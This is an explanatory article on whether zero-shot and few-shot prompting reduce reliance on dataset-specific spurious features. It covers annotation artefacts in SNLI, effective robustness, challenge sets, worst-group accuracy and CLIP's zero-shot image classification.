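# Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Prompting as a Way to Avoid Dataset-Specific Spurious Features

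## What are dataset-specific spurious features, and how is reliance on them measured?

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right label in some data but is not what the task is about, so the link can fail in other data. Models that learn from labelled examples pick up such features easily, because training favours anything that predicts the labels. Zero-shot and few-shot prompting may avoid this problem. The user describes the task in words to a model already trained on a very large body of general text or images, and supplies no labelled examples or only a few. In theory, a model that never trains on a dataset's labels has little chance to learn their quirks. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on image classification, question answering and a few other language tasks.

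To run any such test, we need to know which spurious features a model can learn from a dataset and how to tell whether it relies on them. A well-documented dataset of sentence pairs is a good place to start.

### How single words came to give away the answer in SNLI

In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must judge whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which Samuel Bowman and colleagues released in 2015, contains about 550,000 such pairs. Bowman's team showed captions of Flickr photographs to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. For each caption, the workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true.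 The caption became the premise, and each new sentence became a hypothesis with the matching label.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) describes several habits that workers fell into when writing many sentences based on photo captions. For an entailed sentence, they tended to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or an adjective that the caption did not mention. For a contradiction, they wrote a negation or said that the people in the photograph were sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs include dogs.

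Some of these habits may come from the instructions workers received. These paired the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" with the sample hypotheses "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The first hypothesis replaces "dogs" with a more general noun, and the second adds a purpose.

An annotation artefact is a spurious feature that comes from how people collected or labelled a dataset. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly individual words were associated with a label by dividing the number of times a word appears with that label by its total number of appearances. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word should score about one third. In their count of SNLI hypotheses, the label was contradiction for 84%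 of the 49 occurrences of "cat", 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" and all 52 occurrences of "Nobody".

Each such word is rare, though. Among the five that Gururangan and colleagues found most indicative of contradiction, the most common appears in only 3.2% of the contradictory hypotheses in the training data and the rarest in 0.1%. A few of these words could have little effect by themselves, but there are many of them, and other clues, such as sentence length, add to their effect. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

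Gururangan and colleagues measured how well the clues together predict the label by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, the classifier could not really perform inference, but it still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset whose hypotheses were written in the same way but whose premises came from many genres, the classifier scored 53.9% on genres in the training data and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

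Poliak and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI. On six of the ten inference datasets they tested, the hypothesis-only model clearly beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written the hypotheses to match a label. On several datasets where people had only judged ready-made pairs, the model did no better than the baseline. The writing protocol doesn't explain every case, since the model also did very well on one dataset that researchers had generated automatically.

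This evidence does not prove that a model given both sentences uses the artefacts. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "Easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "Hard" pairs, which it had got wrong. They then tested three leading inference models of the time, all trained as usual on both sentences. The best scored 86.5% on the full test set, 93.4% on the Easy pairs and 72.7% on the Hard pairs. The gap of about 20 points between Easy and Hard pairs suggests heavy reliance on the artefacts. It is probably not a clean measure, because the Hard set can also include ambiguous or badly labelled pairs, which any model would struggle with.

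*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gave a language model trained on SNLI inputs consisting of a single word, with the other sentence left empty. Compared with words that have a weak statistical link to a label in SNLI, strongly linked words raised the model's probability for that label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. A single word can't entail or contradict an empty sentence, so the shift must come from associations between words and labels in the training data.

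### Quirks of a dataset and regularities of the world

The word "cat" predicts contradiction in SNLI, but probably not outside datasets like it. Other spurious features are much more widespread, and the standard example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Reviewers mostly use it as praise, so it predicts a positive review in almost any fairly drawn sample. A competent reader still would not rely on it, because it can also be negated or used sarcastically.

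Researchers disagree somewhat about what makes such a feature spurious. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey by Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), gives the common definition as a feature that does not causally affect the label, but notes that some authors prefer to speak of prediction rules that work for most examples but do not hold in general. It also lists "dataset bias" and "group shift" as other names for much the same thing. Gardner and colleagues argue more strictly that no single word should carry any information about the label in a real language-understanding problem, because meaning depends on how words combine. On that view, "amazing" is as spurious as "cat", though they concede that someone who only wants an accurate classifier of film reviews has good reason to use "amazing" as a cue.

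Their analysis also explains why collecting more data does not remove an artefact. Suppose there are two labels, and that in an unbiased world a given word appears equally often with each. An annotator thinks of an example and, if the word appears with the "wrong" label, discards the example with probability r and thinks of another. In the resulting dataset, the word appears with the favoured label a fraction 1/(2 − r) of the time. This is one half when r = 0 and 1/1.2, or 83%, when r = 0.8. The fraction does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger sample from the same annotators only gives a more precise estimate of the same bias. A test set from those annotators will also have this bias, so a model that exploits the word will score better there too.

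Poliak and colleagues similarly distinguished irregularities of the data from regularities of the world. One of their datasets includes hypotheses stating that a participant in an event was sentient. Their hypothesis-only model correctly predicted that "Experts were sentient" is true and that "The campaign was sentient" is false. This knowledge about experts and campaigns would be equally useful in another dataset, even if it lets the model answer without the premise.

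Avoiding a dataset's labels could at best keep a model from learning spurious features that are specific to those labels. The link between "cat" and contradiction exists only in SNLI's labels, so a model that has never trained on them has almost nowhere to learn it. But the link between "amazing" and praise is common in ordinary text, so a model can learn it without training on labelled reviews.

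It is not always clear whether a feature is specific to a dataset. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work by Rachel Rudinger and others, who found gender, racial, religious and age stereotypes in the hypotheses that SNLI's workers wrote. These stereotypes are artefacts because they entered the dataset through the way it was collected, but they already existed outside it.

### Ways of giving a pretrained model a task

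A pretrained model has learned from a large general collection of text or images before anyone gives it a particular task. Its weights are the numbers that this learning adjusted. The several ways of applying such a model to natural language inference differ in how many labelled examples they use and in what those examples can change. The caption about the two dogs, paired with the false hypothesis that the pets are sitting on a couch, can illustrate them.

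Zero-shot prediction uses no labelled examples of the task. The user turns the pair into a question, such as "Two dogs are running through a field. Does it follow that the pets are sitting on a couch? Answer yes, maybe or no." The model's continuation of the text is its prediction. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in the same sense for question answering, where the model receives only a passage and a question. Image models such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, can do something similar by comparing a picture with a written description of each class. These models have still been trained on an enormous amount of other data, some of which may resemble the task.

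In-context learning places labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so the examples affect the model only while they are in the prompt. For instance, the prompt might contain the dog caption with "There are animals outdoors" and the answer "yes", then the same caption with the sentence about puppies and a stick and the answer "maybe". It would end with the caption and the sentence about the couch, and the model would supply the answer.

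Prompt-based fine-tuning also phrases the task as text to complete, but then trains the model's weights on labelled examples in that form. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, turned each SNLI pair into a sentence with a gap, such as "Two dogs are running through a field? ____, the pets are sitting on a couch." The model scores "Yes" (entailment), "Maybe" (neutral) and "No" (contradiction) as fillers for the gap, and training raises the probability of the correct word. The method adds no new parts to the model because it could already score words in gaps after pretraining.

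Standard fine-tuning drops the phrasing and gives the model the two sentences with a separator between them. A new output layer, whose weights start out random, converts the model's internal representation of the pair into three scores, one for each label. For RoBERTa-large, the language model that Gao and colleagues used, this layer has 2,048 weights for a task with two labels, so it has 3,072 for SNLI, which has three. At first, none of the three outputs is connected with the idea of contradiction. Training on the labelled examples has to create that connection, and it will use whatever distinguishes the labels in the training data, including artefacts.

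With 16 training examples for each label, Gao and colleagues got an average accuracy of 77.2% on SNLI from prompt-based fine-tuning and 48.4% from standard fine-tuning. When they kept the prompt's sentence but shuffled the answer words, so that "Maybe" stood for entailment, "No" for neutral and "Yes" for contradiction, accuracy fell to 60.6%. The model evidently uses some prior understanding of these words and does worse when the labels contradict it. However, these accuracies were measured on SNLI itself, whose test set contains artefacts, so we cannot tell from them whether the prompt-based models rely on the artefacts less.

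Linear probing is the most restricted form of training. It freezes the pretrained model and trains only a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum per label from the numbers the model uses to represent each input. Researchers use it with images more than with text. The evidence does not clearly show that changing so little limits how many quirks of the training data a model picks up. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of tuning image models on DomainNet, a collection of pictures in different styles such as clip art and photographs. Linear probing had the lowest robustness on unfamiliar styles, 61% on average, and full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, had the highest, 73%.

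"Few-shot" describes the number of labelled examples, not the method. It can mean in-context learning with a handful of examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning of either kind on a handful of examples. The two can behave very differently, so it helps to check which one a result concerns.

### Effective robustness

Data from the same source as a reference dataset is in-distribution (ID), and data from another source is out-of-distribution (OOD). For a model trained on SNLI, the SNLI test set is ID and MultiNLI is OOD. A natural distribution shift is a change of source without artificial changes to the examples. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) contrasts natural shifts with synthetic ones, such as added noise or simulated fog, and finds that robustness to synthetic shifts at most weakly predicted robustness to natural ones.

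Comparing two models by their OOD accuracy under a natural shift can be misleading, because models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5. Comparing the size of the drops is not quite right either, because the normal drop may depend on a model's ID accuracy.

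Their solution was to work out what drop is normal. They took 78 image classifiers trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, a large dataset of labelled photographs, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On a suitable scale the points lie close to a straight line. For ImageNetV2, a later attempt to collect the ImageNet test set afresh by the same procedure, the fit was almost perfect. The line predicts how well an ordinary model with a given ID accuracy should do on the new data, and effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats the prediction:

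predicted OOD accuracy = expit(w · logit(ID accuracy) + b)

effective robustness = actual OOD accuracy − predicted OOD accuracy

Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and expit is its inverse, which converts the result back to an accuracy between 0 and 1. The fitted line has slope w and intercept b. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula in this form and also shows that the result can depend heavily on which dataset is the ID test set.

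As an invented example, suppose that the ordinary models give w = 1 and b = −1, and that a new model has an ID accuracy of 80%. The logit of 0.8 is ln 4, or about 1.386. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.386, and expit(0.386) is 0.595, so the line predicts an OOD accuracy of 59.5%. If the model scores 70%, its effective robustness is 10.5 points. Suppose a second model has 90% ID accuracy and 72% OOD accuracy. The line predicts 76.8% OOD, so the second model's effective robustness is −4.8 points, even though it gets more OOD examples right than the first.

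Among the accurate models that Taori and colleagues tested on ImageNetV2, the best had an effective robustness of about 2 points, and none had a gain as large as 10.5 points. Effective robustness can be higher on other distribution shifts, which is one reason not to compare its values across different pairs of datasets.

High effective robustness is also not enough to make a model useful. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. But for one common architecture, this kind of training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points compared with standard training. The models' effective robustness was high mainly because their ID accuracy had dropped so far that the line predicted very low OOD accuracy. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution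 Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), which uses the same definition, describes the ideal model as having both high effective robustness and high OOD accuracy.

The method also works for text with small changes. Awadalla and colleagues plotted average performance on fifteen question-answering datasets against performance on one other, and fitted the line to models given full standard fine-tuning. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, trained models on samples of different sizes from the ID dataset and interpolated between the results to compare two kinds of model at the same ID performance. They used the same curves to measure each model's sample efficiency, meaning how few labelled examples it needs to reach a given ID accuracy.

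All these versions define robustness relative to a chosen group of ordinary models. A different group would give a different line, so the same model could look more or less robust.

### Challenge sets and worst-group accuracy

Unlike effective robustness, a challenge set tests for a particular spurious feature. Its makers pick a feature they suspect models use and assemble test examples on which relying on that feature leads to the wrong answer. To test for the "cat" artefact, one could write pairs in which the premise and hypothesis both mention a cat and the hypothesis plainly follows from the premise. A model that relies on the word would label these pairs as contradictions.

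Wang and colleagues list challenge sets for several language tasks, including inference, question answering, paraphrase detection and identifying which person a pronoun refers to. One early example for question answering adds a distracting sentence to the end of the passage. The best-known challenge set for inference is HANS, which tests whether a model answers "entailment" whenever the two sentences share most of their words.

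The Hard pairs from SNLI serve a similar purpose, but they also show how deleting the examples that contain an artefact can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed pairs and becomes an artefact of those labels. It is safer to balance the feature across the labels, so that it gives the right answer in only half the examples.

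On a balanced set, comparing accuracy on the two halves distinguishes a model that blindly follows the feature from one that guesses at random between two labels. Both score about 50% overall, but the first gets everything right in one half and everything wrong in the other, while the second scores about 50% in each.

Worst-group accuracy applies the same idea to data that was not written for the purpose. The tester groups the examples by label and by whether the spurious feature is present, computes the accuracy within each group, and reports the lowest. Suppose, for simplicity, that a test set has 1,000 pairs and only two labels, contradiction and everything else. The word "cat" appears in 100 pairs, of which 84 are contradictions and 16 are not. One model answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears and is right on 90% of the other 900 pairs, so its overall accuracy is (84 + 810)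 / 1,000, or 89.4%. Another model ignores the word and is right on 90% of the pairs in every group. Their overall accuracies differ by only 0.6 points, but worst-group accuracy is 90% for the second model and zero for the first, which gets all 16 non-contradictions containing "cat" wrong.

The example also shows the measure's weakness, which is that the group that matters most is often tiny. With 16 pairs, one answer changes the result by about six percentage points, so differences of that size between models may well be noise.

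### Indirect and direct evidence

A model may have a small gap between its ID and OOD accuracy because it relies less on features peculiar to the ID dataset. Much of the case for prompting depends on this interpretation, but accuracy can also fall on new data for reasons unrelated to spurious features. Liu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative, and tested them on IMDb, which has whole reviews. Larger models did better on SST-2 but no better on IMDb, so their effective robustness was lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that models trained only on single sentences struggle with paragraphs, and that extra size did not help with this.

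When a model's accuracy drops on a new test set, the simplest alternative to reliance on spurious features is that the new set is harder. For image datasets, there is some evidence against this. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people achieved similar accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so the drop in model accuracy between them does not seem to come from harder images. Many pairs of text datasets differ in length, subject and style of question at once, so it is less clear how much accuracy a perfect reader would lose in moving between them.

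Conversely, a model can rely on a spurious feature and still lose little accuracy on a new dataset that shares it. This is a concern with SNLI and MultiNLI because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both under the same instructions. Liu and colleagues note that in both datasets, most pairs whose sentences share many words are entailments. Negation is also associated with contradiction in both. A model trained on SNLI could rely on these features in MultiNLI too and look robust.

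A small ID-OOD gap is therefore indirect evidence about spurious features. Challenge sets and worst-group accuracy give direct evidence, but only about features the researcher has named in advance. A model can pass a test for word overlap and still rely on the word "cat". Gardner and colleagues ran a statistical test on every word in SNLI and found far more words with a detectable link to a label than earlier studies had picked out, including "for" and "to" with neutral and "there" and "near" with entailment. Few researchers would think to build a challenge set around such words. Effective robustness can reflect the combined effect of many such small cues when a new dataset lacks them, but it cannot identify them or separate their effect from that of longer texts or harder questions.

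## Why might seeing fewer labelled examples leave a model with fewer artefacts?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that cleaning a dataset, for instance by adding examples in which a telltale word appears with the other labels, can never fully solve the problem of artefacts. In their toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would still leave longer combinations to memorise, and if every combination of words were balanced, a model could learn nothing from the dataset.

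Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend giving models only a few labelled examples, or none, as one alternative to training on large labelled datasets. The reasoning is simplest when the model sees no examples.

### The argument for zero examples

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made an early version of the argument when they introduced the language model GPT-3. They wrote that the potential to exploit spurious features grows with the expressiveness of the model and the narrowness of its training data. Fine-tuning combines the two, because it takes a model large enough to absorb a huge body of text and trains it on one narrow dataset. Zero-shot prediction leaves out that step. The argument has four premises:

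1. An artefact is a link between a feature and a label in one labelled dataset.
2. A model that never sees that dataset's labels cannot learn the link from them.
3. A description of the task in words can replace the labels, so the model still knows what to do.
4. The model's pretraining data does not contain the same link.

If all four hold, a zero-shot model can do the task without the artefact. Liu and colleagues apply this reasoning to the word "cat" in SNLI, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, makes the same argument for images.

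A model can't learn from labels it never sees, but it is hard to be sure that it never saw them, because many datasets are on the web and so is much of the text used for pretraining. Brown and colleagues looked for such overlap and found that it had little effect on GPT-3's results for most datasets, though it may have inflated a few. Labels can also influence a model indirectly. CLIP's developers acknowledge that they repeatedly checked its performance on full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled examples, while deciding how to build it. These checks could favour design choices that happen to suit those datasets, though they would not teach the model that a particular feature goes with a particular label.

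A written task description may also be a poor substitute for labels. Brown and colleagues point out that even a person might not know what to produce if asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", since the request doesn't specify a format or what to include. Inference is similarly ambiguous. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts "Two dogs are running through a field" only if both sentences describe the same animals at the same moment. A model can learn that convention from SNLI's labels, but a short prompt may not mention it. A zero-shot model can therefore lose accuracy on SNLI for reasons unrelated to artefacts, and a model that misunderstands the task altogether is useless even though it avoids the artefacts.

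The weakest premise is that the pretraining data does not contain the same link. Brown and colleagues made an exception for spurious features that are widespread in the pretraining text, and the CLIP paper has a similar caveat. The premise seems safe for the link between "cat" and contradiction, but much less safe for negation, because people often use words like "no" and "nobody" to contradict something. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) concludes that pretraining may make spurious correlations better or worse, depending on how its data relate to the task. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) described a spurious link between sentence structure and subject area that language models learn from their training data. The premise is also hard to check, because researchers can only search the pretraining data for features they have already thought of.

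### Rare cues in a small sample

Few-shot methods do use some labels, so they could still learn an artefact, but a small sample will usually not reveal it. Suppose that a word appears in 1% of a dataset's examples. A model fine-tuned on 16 random examples has a 0.99^16, or 85%, chance of never encountering the word. With 512 examples, that chance falls to 0.99^512, or 0.6%.

The figure of 1% is realistic for SNLI. The most common of the five contradiction words from Gururangan and colleagues appears in 3.2% of contradictory hypotheses, which is slightly over 1% of all examples if the word is rare under the other two labels.

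Seeing a word once does not establish that it predicts a label. The significance test from Gardner and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many occurrences would. It compares p̂, the fraction of a word's occurrences that have a given label, with p₀, the fraction expected if the word were uninformative:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, and p₀ is 1/3 for SNLI's three balanced labels. A common convention treats a link as detectable when z exceeds 1.96. Suppose that 70% of a word's occurrences have the label "contradiction". Solving for n gives

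n = 1.96² × (1/3 × 2/3) / (0.7 − 1/3)² ≈ 6.4

so the link becomes detectable after about seven occurrences. If the word appears in 1% of examples, that takes about 700 examples.

This is probably an underestimate. The formula uses an approximation that is only accurate for large n. Also, SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and at this threshold hundreds of harmless ones could look like artefacts by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used a much stricter threshold, at which the same word would need about 41 occurrences, or 4,100 examples. A word with a weaker link to the label, with a true rate of 40% instead of 70%, would need nearly 200 occurrences even at the lenient threshold.

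A model does not run a significance test before using a word. If "cat" appears in one of 16 training examples and that example is a contradiction, training may well strengthen the link between "cat" and the contradiction label. But every other word in the sentence explains the label equally well, so the example provides no particular reason to favour "cat". The calculation shows when the word's link to the label becomes statistically detectable, but the model's behaviour may change earlier or later.

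Gardner and colleagues report two results consistent with this explanation. Their test found far fewer artefacts in a random 24% of SNLI than in the full dataset. They also tried their single-word inputs on a model trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. Words strongly linked to entailment raised that model's probability for entailment by only 2.2 points more than weakly linked words did, compared with 14.7 points for the SNLI model. Gardner and colleagues think RTE's smaller size is the likely reason. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because RTE also contains different kinds of sentences and they used a different pretrained model for it.

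### Common cues and missing counterexamples

The calculation gives a very different result for a feature that many examples share. The table assumes that the feature is linked to a label as strongly as in the example above, so seven occurrences are enough to detect it.

| Share of examples with the feature | Chance that 16 examples contain none | Chance that 512 examples contain none | Examples needed for about seven occurrences |
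|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 7,000 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.006 | 700 |
| 10% | 0.19 | below 0.001 | 70 |
| 50% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 14 |

Sentence length is the clearest example of a common cue, because every hypothesis has a length. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Even a handful of labelled examples can show some sign of this pattern.

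Word overlap is also a common cue, but only if we count partial overlap. Every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise in 8.8% of SNLI's entailment pairs and 0.2% of its other pairs, or about 3% of the whole dataset. Sixteen random examples would include no such pair about 60% of the time. But the premise and hypothesis overlap to some degree in every pair, and a model can learn from any pair that more overlap tends to mean entailment.

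Another disadvantage of a small sample is that it contains few counterexamples to cues like these. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, cite a finding that 90% of the MultiNLI training examples with lexical overlap were entailments. If a cue agrees with the label 90% of the time and all 16 examples in a sample show it, the probability that it is right every time is 0.9^16, or about 0.19. If only half of the dataset's examples show the cue, the probability that 16 random examples include no exception rises to 0.95^16, or about 0.44. A model trained on a sample without exceptions has no evidence that the cue ever fails, while a training set of thousands would include many such failures.

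Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, showed how much these exceptions matter. They fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, where always answering "entailment" gives about 50% accuracy. Among the pretrained models, the fairly small BERT-base scored 62.5% and the larger RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%. They then removed the neutral and contradictory pairs with the most overlap from the training data. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and most of the pretrained models were close to chance once 6.4% of the data was gone. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a similar drop.

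The most useful counterexamples to the assumption that word overlap means entailment are rare. Among MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, Tu and colleagues counted only 727 non-entailments in which every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. A random sample of 512 pairs has about a 39% chance of including none of these, and a sample of 16 has about a 97% chance. Pairs with high but incomplete overlap can also serve as counterexamples, so these figures somewhat overstate the shortage.

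The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the cue. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from HANS, accuracy quickly reached 100%. When they did the same with a challenge set for paraphrase detection, the models struggled to reach 90% even with almost 12,000 training examples. That set includes pairs like "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Its sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS, and the differences in meaning are subtler.

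Very small samples can also create spurious features that the full dataset doesn't have. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a feature that is present half the time, regardless of the label. If there is only one positive example, the feature's value in that example seems to predict the positive label perfectly until a negative example has the same value. With four examples and two labels, such a feature matches every label by chance with probability 1 in 16, so about six in a hundred independent features would look perfectly predictive. With 16 examples, the probability is 1 in 65,536. Unlike annotation artefacts, these accidental cues also fail on the rest of the same dataset, so they should lower in-distribution accuracy too and won't necessarily make a model look less robust.

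### How a model chooses between two cues

The number of counterexamples can't be the whole explanation, because a model may prefer the right feature even when a spurious one fits the training data equally well. Lovering and colleagues start with a fine-tuned BERT model that judges that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences use the same words. The model failed to use information about who did what to whom, although other researchers had shown that a simple classifier could recover it from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy.

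They hypothesise that the choice depends on how easily the model can extract each feature after pretraining and on how much evidence there is against the spurious feature. They measure that evidence as the share of training examples where the spurious feature appears without the target feature, the one that determines the label.

To measure extractability, they train a classifier to detect a feature from successively larger blocks of examples, and add up how badly it predicts each new block. The total, expressed in bits, is the feature's minimum description length, or MDL. If the classifier becomes accurate after a few examples, the MDL is low and the feature is easy to extract. They then compute

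relative extractability = MDL(spurious feature) / MDL(target feature)

so a high value means that the target feature is comparatively easy.

They first tested the hypothesis on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. In the initial 200,000 training sequences, it appeared exactly when the target feature did, so either could predict the label. They then replaced some sequences with counterexamples that contained a 2 but lacked the target. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the model made no errors on new counterexamples once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the training data. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, the target's MDL was about a thousand times the spurious feature's, and the model kept making errors even when a large share of its training examples were counterexamples.

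In the second set of experiments, the models had to classify English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. For example, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, because "ever" needs a negation in the right position. The spurious feature here is that the sentence contains a negative word. For each of 20 such pairs of features, Lovering and colleagues started with 2,000 training examples and found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a fine-tuned model did almost perfectly.

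The easier the target feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the required share of counterexamples was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained language model, but only −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models learned to use it even without counterexamples. Similarly, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier image experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which models sometimes relied on a less predictive feature because its relationship to the label was simpler.

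This suggests that a sample of 16 examples may be harmless even if none of them is an exception to the overlap cue. If pretraining has made the relation between the sentences' meanings as easy to extract as their shared words, the model may use that relation anyway. If overlap is much easier to extract, the model will probably rely on it, since a small sample contains few or no exceptions to correct it.

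T5 needed more counterexamples than BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. Lovering and colleagues suspect this is because they gave it a new classification layer instead of using the text-in, text-out format of its pretraining, but they had trouble training it in that format and could not compare the two. If they are right, phrasing the task as text may make what the model already knows easier to use, which may be a reason to prefer prompts to a new output layer.

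These results have limits. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They also varied the share of counterexamples in training sets of roughly fixed size, so we can't tell whether the share or the absolute number matters more. The difference matters for few-shot learning because a random sample of 16 examples has, on average, the same share of counterexamples as the full dataset but far fewer of them. All their models were also fine-tuned, and *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that extending the idea of extractability to examples in a prompt is not straightforward.

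### Predictions

If avoiding labels avoids artefacts, zero-shot models should have higher OOD accuracy than fully fine-tuned models with the same ID accuracy. This advantage, called effective robustness, should shrink as a model trains on more labelled examples. Liu and colleagues predict that more sample-efficient models, which need fewer labelled examples to reach a given ID accuracy, should do better on other datasets because they have had less exposure to the original dataset's quirks. Extra labels should also improve accuracy most on the original dataset and others collected in the same way, and little or not at all on more distant ones.

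The benefit of seeing fewer examples should depend on the type of cue. A model should mostly need hundreds or thousands of examples to learn links between individual words and labels, but it could start relying on length or word overlap much sooner. A few-shot model might therefore ignore a word cue such as "cat" and still fail on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap. For common cues, more labels might improve robustness once the model has seen enough counterexamples, contrary to the simple argument that fewer labels mean fewer artefacts.

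Zero-shot prediction should offer little protection against spurious features that are already common in the pretraining data. If the format of the task affects which features are easy to extract, prompt-based fine-tuning should be more robust than standard fine-tuning on the same few examples. This difference should shrink as the number of examples grows, because they eventually outweigh the model's initial biases.

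## What did zero-shot image classification show?

The first large test of these predictions used photographs and appeared in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 2021 paper on CLIP by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI. CLIP can classify pictures from class names alone, but researchers can also train a classifier on top of it with ImageNet's labels. This lets them compare the same model with and without those labels.

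### How CLIP turns class names into a classifier

CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and text that its developers collected from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included the entries of WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its class names. CLIP could therefore have seen a picture of an otter next to the word "otter" before it was tested "zero-shot".

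Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words accompanying each image. It learned slowly, probably because so many different texts could go with the same picture. They then switched to an easier task, called contrastive training, in which the model only has to work out which text belongs to which image:

1. Take a batch of N image-text pairs. For CLIP, N was 32,768.
2. One network, the image encoder, converts each image into a list of numbers. Another, the text encoder, converts each text into a list of the same length.
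3. For every possible pairing of an image i with a text j, compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher the more closely they point in the same direction. Multiply it by a scale factor, also learned in training, to get a score s(i, j).
4. Adjust both networks to raise the scores of the N true pairs relative to the N² − N false ones.

For image i, whose true text is also number i, the quantity that training reduces is

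loss = −ln( exp(s(i, i)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, N))] )

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right text. A model that gives all 32,768 texts equal probability has a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4, while one that gives the right text a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Training also computes the same loss in the other direction, from texts to images, and averages the two.

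To classify a photograph, the user replaces the captions with one short text for each class, such as "A photo of a banana." CLIP picks the text that best matches the image. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with the banana text and 0.25 with "A photo of a lemon." Multiplying these by the scale factor, at its maximum of 100, gives scores of 30 and 25. Since exp(30) is about 148 times exp(25), CLIP would give "banana" a probability of 99.3% if these were the only two classes.

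The template helps because captions are rarely a single word. It raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over class names alone, and averaging the text representations from 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. Some class names are also ambiguous without context. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and in a dataset of pets, "boxer" means a breed of dog, but CLIP could interpret it as an athlete. Adding "a type of pet" to the template helped on that dataset.

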